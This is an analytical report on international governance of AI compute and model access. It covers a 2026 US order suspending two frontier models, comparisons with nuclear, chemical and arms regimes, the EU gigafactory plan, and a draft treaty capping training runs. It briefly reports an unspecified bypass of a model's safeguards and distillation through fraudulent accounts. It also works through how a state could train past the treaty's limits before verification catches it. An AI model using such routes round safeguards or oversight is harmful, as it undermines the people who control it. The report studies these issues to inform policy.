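In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off API access. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, and left its other models running.

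Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which it argued other public models could also find. This account comes from the company subject to the directive, and the government did not publish its own. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that by 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access.

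National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order is hard to reconcile with the 2014 opinion that using software online is not an export. It was also difficult to apply narrowly, because many companies build a model into their own products, and a foreign employee may be using Fable through a sales tool without knowing it.

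When a model runs on its provider's own machines, only the provider can switch it off, so the provider's home state has by far the most power. If that state does nothing, the user's home state can still act. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. No government could have cut off a model this way if its weights had been published. Blocking is weaker when the provider does not cooperate, since users can disguise their location. If the user's home state does nothing, the provider's home state loses little power, because it can still give orders to the company. The state hosting the servers matters less than it does for rented chips, since a provider can usually move its service elsewhere.

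Ending users' access to a model does not take back what they have already learned from it. A developer can collect a model's answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

### How four older regimes work

**Fissile material.** The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to place their nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Plant operators measure their uranium and plutonium and regularly balance the books:

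*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

A plant that starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 120 kg and ships 110 kg should have 510 kg left. If it can find only 508 kg, someone has to work out whether the missing 2 kg is a measurement error or a theft. Inspectors check the plant's records using scales, samples, seals and cameras. Small errors matter because the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb.

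Accounting for nuclear material only works for material that a state declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its parties to supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

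The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons while allowing the chemical industry to operate. It sorts the riskiest chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use. Each state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as research. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that factories use in large amounts, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. States declare plants that exceed set quantities, and an international organisation in The Hague inspects some of them.

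The limits on trade with non-parties follow the same scale. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with them, and since 2000 the ban has also covered Schedule 2. They may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties that certify a peaceful use. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has ever done so. Lists also have gaps. Chlorine, which Syrian forces used as a weapon, is on no schedule because too many industries need it. The convention still prohibits that use, because it bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon.

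**Ozone-depleting substances.** Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993, and later restricted trade with them in products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could be exempted if the members agreed that it was following the protocol's rules. In the ten-state example above, this kind of penalty on outsiders made joining worthwhile.

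Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of ozone-depleting substances per person a year got ten extra years to meet most of the targets. A fund, which has since provided several billion dollars, paid the extra cost of changing their factories. Every UN member state eventually joined. Producers had also found substitutes, so joining did not mean giving up refrigeration, whereas a government that wants advanced AI has no comparable substitute.

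The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which covers conventional arms, leaves each export decision to the exporting state. A party must run a licensing system and refuse exports that would break a UN arms embargo or that it knows would be used for genocide or certain war crimes. For other exports, it weighs the risk of serious human-rights abuses and refuses if the risk is "overriding". Parties report their exports once a year and may leave out sensitive information. No inspectors check their decisions. Russia has never signed, and the United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

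### What differs

| | Can it be counted? | Can it be copied? | Can it be used from afar? | Can it be recalled? | How concentrated is supply? | How fast does it age? | How large is civilian use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Chips, yes; their use, only through logs or meters | No | Yes | Yes, the provider can end the rental | Very, for leading chips | Competitive for a few years | Very large |
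| Model weights | Not after a leak or release | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, if someone hosts them | No | A few leading developers, but many publishers | Months behind newer models; abilities remain | Very large |
| API access | Yes, in the provider's logs | Not the model, but its answers | Yes | Yes, at once, by the provider | A few leading providers | The provider updates it | Very large |
| Fissile material | Yes, by weight | No | No | Sometimes, under supply contracts | Few states enrich uranium | Hardly at all | Large for reactor fuel, small for weapons-grade material |
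| Listed chemicals | Yes, by weight | Factories can make more | No | No, but owners can destroy them | Low for common chemicals | Varies; some agents decay in storage | From almost none to very large |
| Ozone-depleting substances | Yes, by weight | Factories can make more | No | Not after they escape | Fairly high in 1987 | Decades in the air | Very large in 1987, much smaller now |
| Conventional arms | Yes, by item | Factories can copy simple ones | Rarely | Rarely, but suppliers can withhold parts | High for fighter jets, low for rifles | Decades | Small, mostly sporting guns |

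A few governments have unusual leverage over chips because supply is concentrated. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked because its members controlled most of the market. Acting together, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would control even more of the market for advanced chips and the machines that make them. They could refuse to supply a country that lets its data centres serve barred customers. If that country wants data centres, the lost supply might well outweigh the income from those customers. However, the five governments would have to agree among themselves, and nobody could impose the same penalty on them. Their leverage also shrinks as China's own chips improve.

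Chip suppliers also gain power because chips become outdated quickly. A data centre needs new ones every few years to stay competitive, so a threat to future exports can influence an operator that already has all the servers it wants today. Enriched uranium gives suppliers less lasting influence, because a state that has enough for a bomb needs nothing more from them.

Controls on model weights need much wider participation. Suppose ten states can each train a model with a certain dangerous ability, and nine of them prevent its release. If a company in the tenth publishes its weights, the other nine have only delayed the release. In the earlier ten-state example, each additional member added the same benefit, but here a ninth member may add almost nothing. A trade ban could punish the tenth state but would not retrieve the published copies. Controls on API access, by contrast, could be mostly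 effective if only the handful of states with leading providers took part, as long as those providers kept their weights secure.

### Is compute like uranium?

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI projects above a certain level of capability or compute. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues made the fullest case for governing compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute, unlike data and algorithms, is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated. A large data centre needs a great deal of power and cooling, suppliers can refuse to sell it chips, and inspectors can count those it has.

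*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task of checking compliance much as the IAEA does. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared uses of compute are what their owners claim, and that nobody is hiding other data centres. The paper also describes a possible bargain in which exporters able to verify how buyers use their chips could sell to countries they now exclude altogether, as suppliers of nuclear fuel do under safeguards. It shares two authors with the 2024 paper, so the agreement between the two is not independent support. Baker, Kulp and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, that many of the necessary devices do not exist yet or have not been properly tested.

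In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject non-proliferation as a model for AI. They think it is infeasible to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling. They also warn that restricting AI to a few organisations would create single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse.

The critics are right that the amount of plutonium a bomb needs is set by physics and will be much the same in ten years, while the compute needed for a given level of AI keeps falling. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that this compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years. The 750 H100s that the American rule allows would take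 more than ten years to train it today, but less than six months then. The estimate is uncertain, and with a halving time of 14 months, at the slow end of the estimated range, the later run would take almost two years. In either case, a fixed threshold lets through more capable models every year.

Compute is also harder to account for than nuclear material. Plutonium missing from a store still exists, and inspectors may find traces of it. A chip looks the same after training a forbidden model as it did before, so inspectors need trustworthy records of what it did. Uranium's enrichment level also gives some indication of its purpose, because power reactors usually run on uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent. But the same chips can train either a translation program or a model that writes cyberattacks.

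The analogy between compute and plutonium fails once training ends. Plutonium ends up inside the bomb, so controlling the material also controls the weapon. Training compute produces a file, and whoever has the file no longer needs the data centre that produced it, only the far fewer chips needed to run it. Safeguards on compute could at most stop a model before training finishes or limit how widely people use it.

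Uranium is therefore a fair comparison for large clusters of advanced chips, but a poor one for weights and API access. Chemicals are a better comparison for civilian use, because most users of AI chips, like most buyers of phosgene, have harmless purposes and would not accept nuclear-style inspections. Like the chemical schedules, the American rule of 2026 exempts small amounts and a few harmless uses. But the way it is administered is closest to the Arms Trade Treaty, because one government decides on each licence and no international inspector checks the decision or the data centre.

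## Agreements to share compute and model access

Some agreements commit governments to supplying resources rather than withholding chips, as export controls do. These resources include money for a shared supercomputer, time on it, or access to a restricted model. A government falls short if it does not pay, build, or admit users as promised.

### How EuroHPC divides a supercomputer

The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). EuroHPC JU has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 AI Factories, which give start-ups and small firms free help with AI, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

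EuroHPC's 2021 regulation divides a supercomputer's computing time according to who funds it. The EU may pay up to 35 per cent of the cost of buying and running a mid-range machine. If the machine costs €100 million and the EU pays €35 million, the EU controls 35 per cent of the computing time and the host country controls the rest. Countries that host a machine together agree among themselves how to split their share. For the largest machines, the EU can pay up to half the cost and receive up to half the time.

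Researchers, public bodies and companies can apply for the EU's share of computing time on EuroHPC supercomputers if they are based in a member state or in a country that has joined the relevant EU funding programmes. EuroHPC's governing board can admit others in justified cases. Public-sector users and small firms working on their own innovations pay nothing. Other commercial users pay market prices and can have at most a fifth of the EU's time. The board tracks how much time each country's users get and can adjust the balance.

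If participating states pay late or only in part, the Commission may reduce, suspend or end the EU's contribution to EuroHPC. This penalty is stronger than anything in the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it is awkward to use because cutting a joint body's budget also hurts the states that paid on time.

### From supercomputers to gigafactories

In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced plans for AI gigafactories, which are much larger data centres for training and running very large models. By that June, companies and public bodies had proposed 60 sites in 16 member states (European Commission, *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories*, 2025).

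EuroHPC needed a new legal basis for the AI gigafactories, which the Council of the European Union adopted in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). The EU pays up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host country must at least match that. A private consortium pays the rest, including all the running costs. Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, contrasts this with the AI Factories, where the EU and national governments split the cost equally, and thinks the gigafactories look more like a subsidy for private enterprise.

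Computing time is again divided in proportion to funding. If the EU and the host each pay 17 per cent, each gets 17 per cent of the time for at least five years, and the consortium can sell the other 66 per cent. A board of public funders must approve in advance any deal with a non-European customer that might threaten the EU's security or autonomy. EAIF (2026), which represents AI associations, wanted a stricter rule that reserved capacity for Europeans and, in particular, excluded the large American cloud companies.

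EuroHPC opened the competition on 30 July 2026, with two categories of site. The funding figures below come from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website.

| | Lot 1, smaller sites | Lot 2, larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
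| EU money for all sites | Up to €2 billion | Up to €3 billion |
| Final size, compared with the most powerful AI Factory | At least 3 times | At least 4 times |
| Deadline for bids, as of 5 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The advertised €30 billion consists of €5 billion from the EU, an equal amount from host countries and an expected €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) puts the committed EU money at about €1 billion, which is what the first phase would cost the EU if it filled all seven places at the maximum. The remaining €4 billion depends on an EU budget from 2028 that governments have not yet agreed, so the EU, like its slower members, has promised money it does not have.

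### Which governments pledged money

Before bidding opened, each government had to decide whether to support a site on its own territory. EuroHPC JU explained the terms in answers it published before the call. A pledge binds the government to pay if a consortium wins with a site in that country, and otherwise lapses. National governments have no say in choosing the winners. A government that pledges but does not host a site can still buy computing time from the others. Governments that pledge nothing take no part in the joint purchase.

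Eighteen of the 27 member states signed the purchase agreement. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia did not. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, citing Politico, puts the total pledged at about €3 billion. That is more than enough for the first phase but well below the €5 billion that host countries would owe if all seven sites went ahead at full size. France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia each pledged €100 million, enough to match the EU's first payment to a smaller site, with nothing left for the second.

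Most of the nine cited tight budgets. The Dutch government wrote in March that its current budget had no room for the commitment and that it did not want to tie itself to a large advance purchase from centres that might never be built. The Netherlands is one of the EU's richer members and home to ASML, so its refusal looks more like a judgement about the project than a lack of money. Some other governments had already funded smaller AI centres and preferred to focus on those.

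These countries lose less by staying out than it might seem. A Romanian start-up can still apply for free computing time from the EU's share of a gigafactory in Poland, although Romania pledged nothing. This is mild free-riding, since Romania pays into the EU budget. But Poland controls the computing time it paid for and can reserve it for Polish users. In Barrett's model of pollution, by contrast, outsiders enjoy the full benefit of what the members achieve.

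Some governments that are slow to regulate AI are still willing to fund it. Six states had not chosen an authority to enforce the AI Act by November 2026. Of these, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia signed the gigafactory agreement, while Austria, Belgium and Bulgaria did not. Cyprus and Malta had named their authorities but also did not sign.

### The delay of November 2026

In a November article on missed AI deadlines, Politico reported that the EU had postponed its support for seven gigafactories because member states needed more time to complete their budgets, according to Ot.gr.

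The official account, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), confirms the reason but extends the deadline only for the four smaller sites, to 4 February 2027. Bids for the three larger sites were still due on 3 December. The original deadline for both categories was 12 November, so the smaller sites had received two extensions and the larger ones one. For technical reasons, all bidders also had to resubmit their documents, including those who had already finished.

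The timing fits the explanation. Under the terms published before the call, a government whose 2026 budget was unfinished could make a provisional pledge if it confirmed the money six weeks before bids closed. If the final call kept that rule, the original deadline of 3 December required firm pledges by 22 October. EuroHPC announced the extension in late October. The new February deadline would move the date for firm pledges to 24 December, by which time many parliaments will have voted on next year's budget.

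Chayes and Chayes would excuse this sort of delay, because a finance minister cannot promise money that parliament has not approved. The delay was also predictable, since EAIF had warned in March that the timetable would be hard for countries whose 2026 budgets were already settled. Jan Kavalírek, a former Czech government envoy for AI who is involved in his country's bid, said that some papers had evidently not arrived on time, and Mitk.am, an Armenian site, quotes him asking member states to keep to the original schedule. Sedlák, in *Sliby vs. realita*, blames bureaucracy for holding up the Czech project.

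National budgets may not be the main obstacle, though. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* cites three unnamed participants in the bidding who say that few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The call reportedly requires sites to divide their capacity equally between training models and running them, while the industry experts quoted put demand at about 30 per cent training and 70 per cent running. The article also claims that public money covers only the AI chips, which appears to be wrong, since EuroHPC's published terms include memory, networking, cooling and software. But the terms exclude the building and its power supply, so public money will cover less than 34 per cent of the cost of a whole site.

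Some companies have stopped waiting for the EU's gigafactories. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'Europe mise gros sur ses futures gigafactories d'IA* reports that Schwarz, the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is building a data centre south of Berlin without EU money, and that the French developer Mistral borrowed almost €1 billion for one with 13,800 Nvidia chips. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called it "completely stupid" to organise the gigafactories country by country. He is probably right that engineers would choose fewer and larger sites. But the national money comes from governments that want a site at home, and most of them seem unlikely to pay for one in a neighbouring country.

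### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

The United States offers access to compute on a different basis, because its companies design most of the chips and its government licenses their export. On 12 December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains, with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, India in February and the Netherlands in June.

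The declaration's signatories say they will work together on the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI needs, and protect sensitive technology from countries they distrust. The declaration is not a treaty, and it does not guarantee any country a set number of chips. It also sets no common rule on re-exports, so a country that buys American chips still has to follow the terms of the American licence.

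Membership in Pax Silica has not exempted countries from American controls either. Singapore was among the first to sign, but came under the new American licence requirement for advanced chips less than a year later. The Netherlands also signed, but the defence bill still included the MATCH Act. Membership may still help countries find investors or suppliers of minerals, but governments that joined for more reliable access to chips have gained little.

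The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered created in July 2025, has no member states. American-led groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications, and the US government can back the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. The companies must comply with American export controls. A foreign buyer's duties come from its contract and the export licence, so if the chips never arrive, its government can make a commercial complaint but cannot invoke a treaty.

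The Gulf deals, which Washington negotiated separately, are more concrete. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The licences permit these purchases but do not oblige Nvidia to deliver by any particular date.

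### What New Delhi promised

Poorer countries received no enforceable promise of access to AI at the New Delhi summit, despite much discussion of it. The declaration's Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a voluntary framework, so a government would not breach it by failing to provide access.

India's own scheme offered local researchers and start-ups about 38,000 chips at subsidised rates. It shows that a government can widen access when it controls a budget and can buy the hardware. But the scheme predates the summit and serves Indian users. A ministry in Malawi that wants computing time would have to ask a supplier, a donor or a neighbouring country, and the declaration gives it no stronger claim on any of them than before.

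### Access to restricted models

Governments also seek access to models that companies have not released, or have released only to a few customers. They may want to test a model for dangers. They may also want to use it, for example to find flaws in their own software before an attacker does, but permission to test a model does not cover such use.

Most model access has come through agreements between a government institute and a company. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it study major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. No treaty entitled either institute to this access, and the companies could have declined.

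Claude Mythos Preview made access to models more important, because Anthropic judged it too good at finding software flaws for general release. In April 2026 the company offered it to selected technology firms and maintainers of important software so that they could repair their systems first. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Anthropic chose who got access, and a government left off the list had no procedure for appealing.

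The European Commission has the legal power to evaluate models without a company's consent, which the British institute needs for its access. But that power is for checking compliance, and would not let a French hospital or a Polish bank use the model to look for flaws in its own network. The Act may also not apply to a model that a company keeps off the European market.

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which showed that access to models could depend on a state. No other country had an agreement with Washington that the order could have broken. The following month, according to the Russian site 72news.ru, European countries planned large investments in their own models so that nobody could block their access to advanced ones. The gigafactory plan predates the order by more than a year, so the order cannot have caused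 it, but it did give the plan's supporters a better argument. When EU leaders met in Dublin in November, reducing dependence on the United States and China was a main item on the agenda.

### Does the prospect of access buy safeguards?

The best evidence that offering access to technology can secure compliance comes from Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company with close ties to the Emirati state, had Chinese investments and used Chinese equipment. Under American pressure, it sold the investments and began to replace the equipment. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under a security agreement that both governments backed. The reward was large, and American suppliers could withhold it from G42 alone until the company had acted.

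Malaysia's experience is less encouraging. It introduced its permit rule for American AI chips in the same month that news broke of American plans to restrict sales to the country, and the licence requirement of November 2026 still applied to it. Perhaps American officials thought Malaysia enforced the rule too weakly.

In both cases the safeguards were meant to keep chips and know-how from China. An Emirati data centre with an acceptable owner could meet every American condition and still be used to train a dangerous model.

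The EU could have used compute to encourage wider safeguards, but so far has not. The regulation on gigafactories does not require host countries to have an authority to enforce the AI Act in order to receive funding. Hungary could therefore win a publicly funded site without having anyone to inspect the AI systems that companies build there. The EU could easily add such a condition to a later round. This might also work better than the threat of court action, because a government that wants a data centre would have to qualify by a set date.

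Countries outside the EU face a similar condition, but it concerns security rather than AI safety. A government can sign a cooperation agreement that sets out how its companies may join a consortium and use a gigafactory. The EU has not required those governments to adopt anything like the AI Act in return.

Countries that rely on a foreign chip supplier can find it hard to switch, and they depend on that supplier's government for export licences. All the gigafactory bids known to Clubic planned to use Nvidia chips, and software written for Nvidia's CUDA programming platform is expensive to move to another maker's hardware. The EU requires a gigafactory's majority owners to be European, but no consortium had firmly committed to using European chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies. These may help when a company has a backlog of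 orders, but the three companies cannot deliver the chips if the US government refuses an export licence.

How much a country loses when a supplier cuts it off also depends on whether it was getting chips or access to a model. If the United States stopped selling chips to Europe, a finished gigafactory could run for years on the ones it had, though it would gradually fall behind, whereas the foreign customers of Fable 5 lost the model at once. The gigafactories would therefore protect Europe against another order like the one in June only if European developers had a comparable model to run on them.

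## Draft treaties to limit advanced AI, and how they treat states that stay out

No treaty in force limits what a government or company may train once it has enough chips. Export controls and sharing schemes only affect who gets chips and models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would set such limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft has 15 articles and a commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and that many of its numbers are guesses.

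The draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for this ability before a model exists, so the draft limits the size of training runs, the ownership of chips and some kinds of research. The draft treats any developer that exceeds the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose.

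### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would run inspections and update the limits. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten or loosen a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

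Other parties can suggest amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. The council's own amendments bind every party as soon as its members agree. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A government that ratified this treaty would therefore accept future duties that it could neither foresee nor vote on. Scher and colleagues want only a few states to decide on amendments so that the rules can keep up with the technology. The aim is sensible, but many parliaments would probably refuse to ratify on those terms.

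The consensus rule also protects China and the United States, the two states with the most AI development. The council must reach consensus to approve a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) or to find that a state has violated the agreement, so either country could block an inspection or finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

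The draft partly makes up for this by having the United States and China each run their own verification, using their intelligence agencies and everything the technical body learns. The two could then monitor each other without needing a vote. Brazil or Japan would have no comparable protection if it suspected either of them of a violation.

### What members would have to do

The draft's main limits depend on the amount of compute. It uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its unit of computing capacity.

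| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance reporting and approval |
| Training a model | Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Keeping chips together or networked | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

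The ban would cover models as large as some that companies already train. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, since their weights are often public, but nobody could legally develop them much further. For training in the middle band, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing, so a French company would need both countries' permission to train a model smaller than ones it had already released.

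Each member has 120 days from entry into force to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and register its chips. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. Broken chips stay on the register until someone certifies their destruction. Owners can keep their chips and use them remotely, but if inspectors can't confirm what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

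Even governments acting in good faith would breach this timetable. The same draft's appendix on locating chips gives an estimate of about two years for registering clusters of between 16 and 100 chips, so a state that followed the appendix exactly would miss the treaty's deadline by some 20 months. Many states would probably be late anyway. Most EU states were late in naming their AI Act authorities, which is much easier than searching a country for chips.

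Members must also prevent anyone from conducting, teaching or publishing research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Research on narrower uses, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal. Each government needs an agency that knows the relevant researchers and can punish violations. Some states could not afford to staff such an agency, and the articles create no fund like the Montreal Protocol's to help them.

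### States that stay out, break the rules or leave

The draft sets a presumption against selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any state outside the agreement, and a presumption of approval for AI chip sales to members. Members could sell other advanced chips to outside states only with the technical body's authorisation. The draft counts every chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process as advanced, so selling an outside state chips for cars might require authorisation.

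This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, and it would make staying out expensive for most countries. A hold-out could still rent chips in a member state, where inspectors would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues mention that members could later ban both these rentals and API access to models. Allowing rentals seems wiser, at least at first, because a government whose companies can rent monitored chips has less reason to build its own secret data centre.

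If a member suspects another of cheating, it notifies that state and the council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then orders an inspection, inspectors must have access within 24 hours. A state found in violation can face extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of chips.

Article XII goes much further by allowing a member to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the attacker must publicly explain what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. However, one member can act alone, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. Because the council decides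 by consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike unless the attacker agreed.

The draft bases this right on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state can also act against an attack that is about to happen. Bombing a data centre because it might produce a dangerous model would require a much broader reading of self-defence. The treaty's members cannot change the law on self-defence for non-members by agreeing among themselves, and the Charter prevails over conflicting treaties.

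A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must first hand over or destroy all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. These terms are strict because North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions. But a government that leaves to build superintelligence has little reason to give up its chips first, and it would be hard to force the United States or China to do so.

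Scher and colleagues suggest stronger safeguards that they left out of the articles. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips could be designed to stop working without regular approval from several governments. Either measure would make withdrawal less dangerous, though a foreign-controlled switch would be an attractive target for hackers.

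### A state that registers nothing

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in training, about the speed assumed earlier for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. The time for a training run is

*time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second for each chip)*

One chip would need 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 79 years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Using more chips would shorten the time proportionally, if connecting them caused no loss of performance.

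| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | The draft's estimate for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 1.2 days |

The draft's estimates are shorter because they are based on 8-bit numbers and half the chip's top speed, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast. A cautious inspector should use the shorter times.

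If nine of ten states registered all their chips and the tenth registered none of its 1,000, the tenth could reach the banned level in 29 days. Its chips would have cost about $31 million at the 2025 prices in the draft, which almost any government could afford. In the 120 days that members have to complete their registers, the chips could perform about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a well-known model from early 2025. If the tenth state were a member, the training itself would be a violation, but its register would not yet be late when the run ended.

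The other nine states' registers do not slow this run. Their export ban helps only if it keeps the tenth state from getting the chips. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The state in this example would need 1 per cent of the lower figure.

The complaints procedure could interrupt a 29-day run if someone noticed it in the first three weeks. It could hardly stop a three-day run on 10,000 chips, though foreign intelligence agencies would have a better chance of finding a site of that size before the run began. If the tenth state has not joined, it has no duty to answer questions or let inspectors in, and the members can respond only with sanctions, sabotage or force.

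A single training run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would probably not be a disaster. The draft sets the limit below the level it treats as dangerous with 2025 methods, partly to leave a margin for better methods. It allows at most 16 chips outside a monitored facility, and the same run on 16 chips would take so long that few would attempt it. The limits therefore work reasonably well against a company or a university, but less well against a government prepared to hide a medium-sized data centre.

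### What inspectors could detect

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews ways to locate chips, check how they are being used and confirm the results of tests on models. Scher is also the first author of the draft treaty, so the paper and the treaty are not independent. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each meant to work alone if the others fail. They consider only thousands of chips running for several months, so the imaginary state's 1,000 chips running for 29 days fall below that scale.

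The table combines the main methods in the two studies. The last column is an inference from the access each method needs.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Use in a state that has not joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and sales records | Chips sold but not declared | Within a year | Partial, through sellers in member states |
| Inspections and cameras | Chips added to or removed from a known site | Within about two years, often sooner | None without permission |
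| Chips that report their location | Where each chip is | Two to four years | Only if its chips have the feature |
| Security features in chips | What a chip has computed | Needs more research and possibly new chips | Only if its chips have the features |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Work that differs from the declared work | Needs more research | None without permission |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Needs more research | None without permission |
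| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, training or research | Ready, but uncertain | Mostly people who leave the country |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, training or research | Ready, but uncertain | Yes |

The verification methods that give the most precise evidence are the furthest from ready, and Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review would need years of research before use. Until then, they propose relying on physical access. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras without waiting for new hardware, if governments let them in.

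#### Checking what the chips do

A data centre could log its work, and inspectors could repeat part of it to see whether they get the same result. They would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak the model. Building one could take years, because either government might suspect that a supplier had hidden a flaw in the chips.

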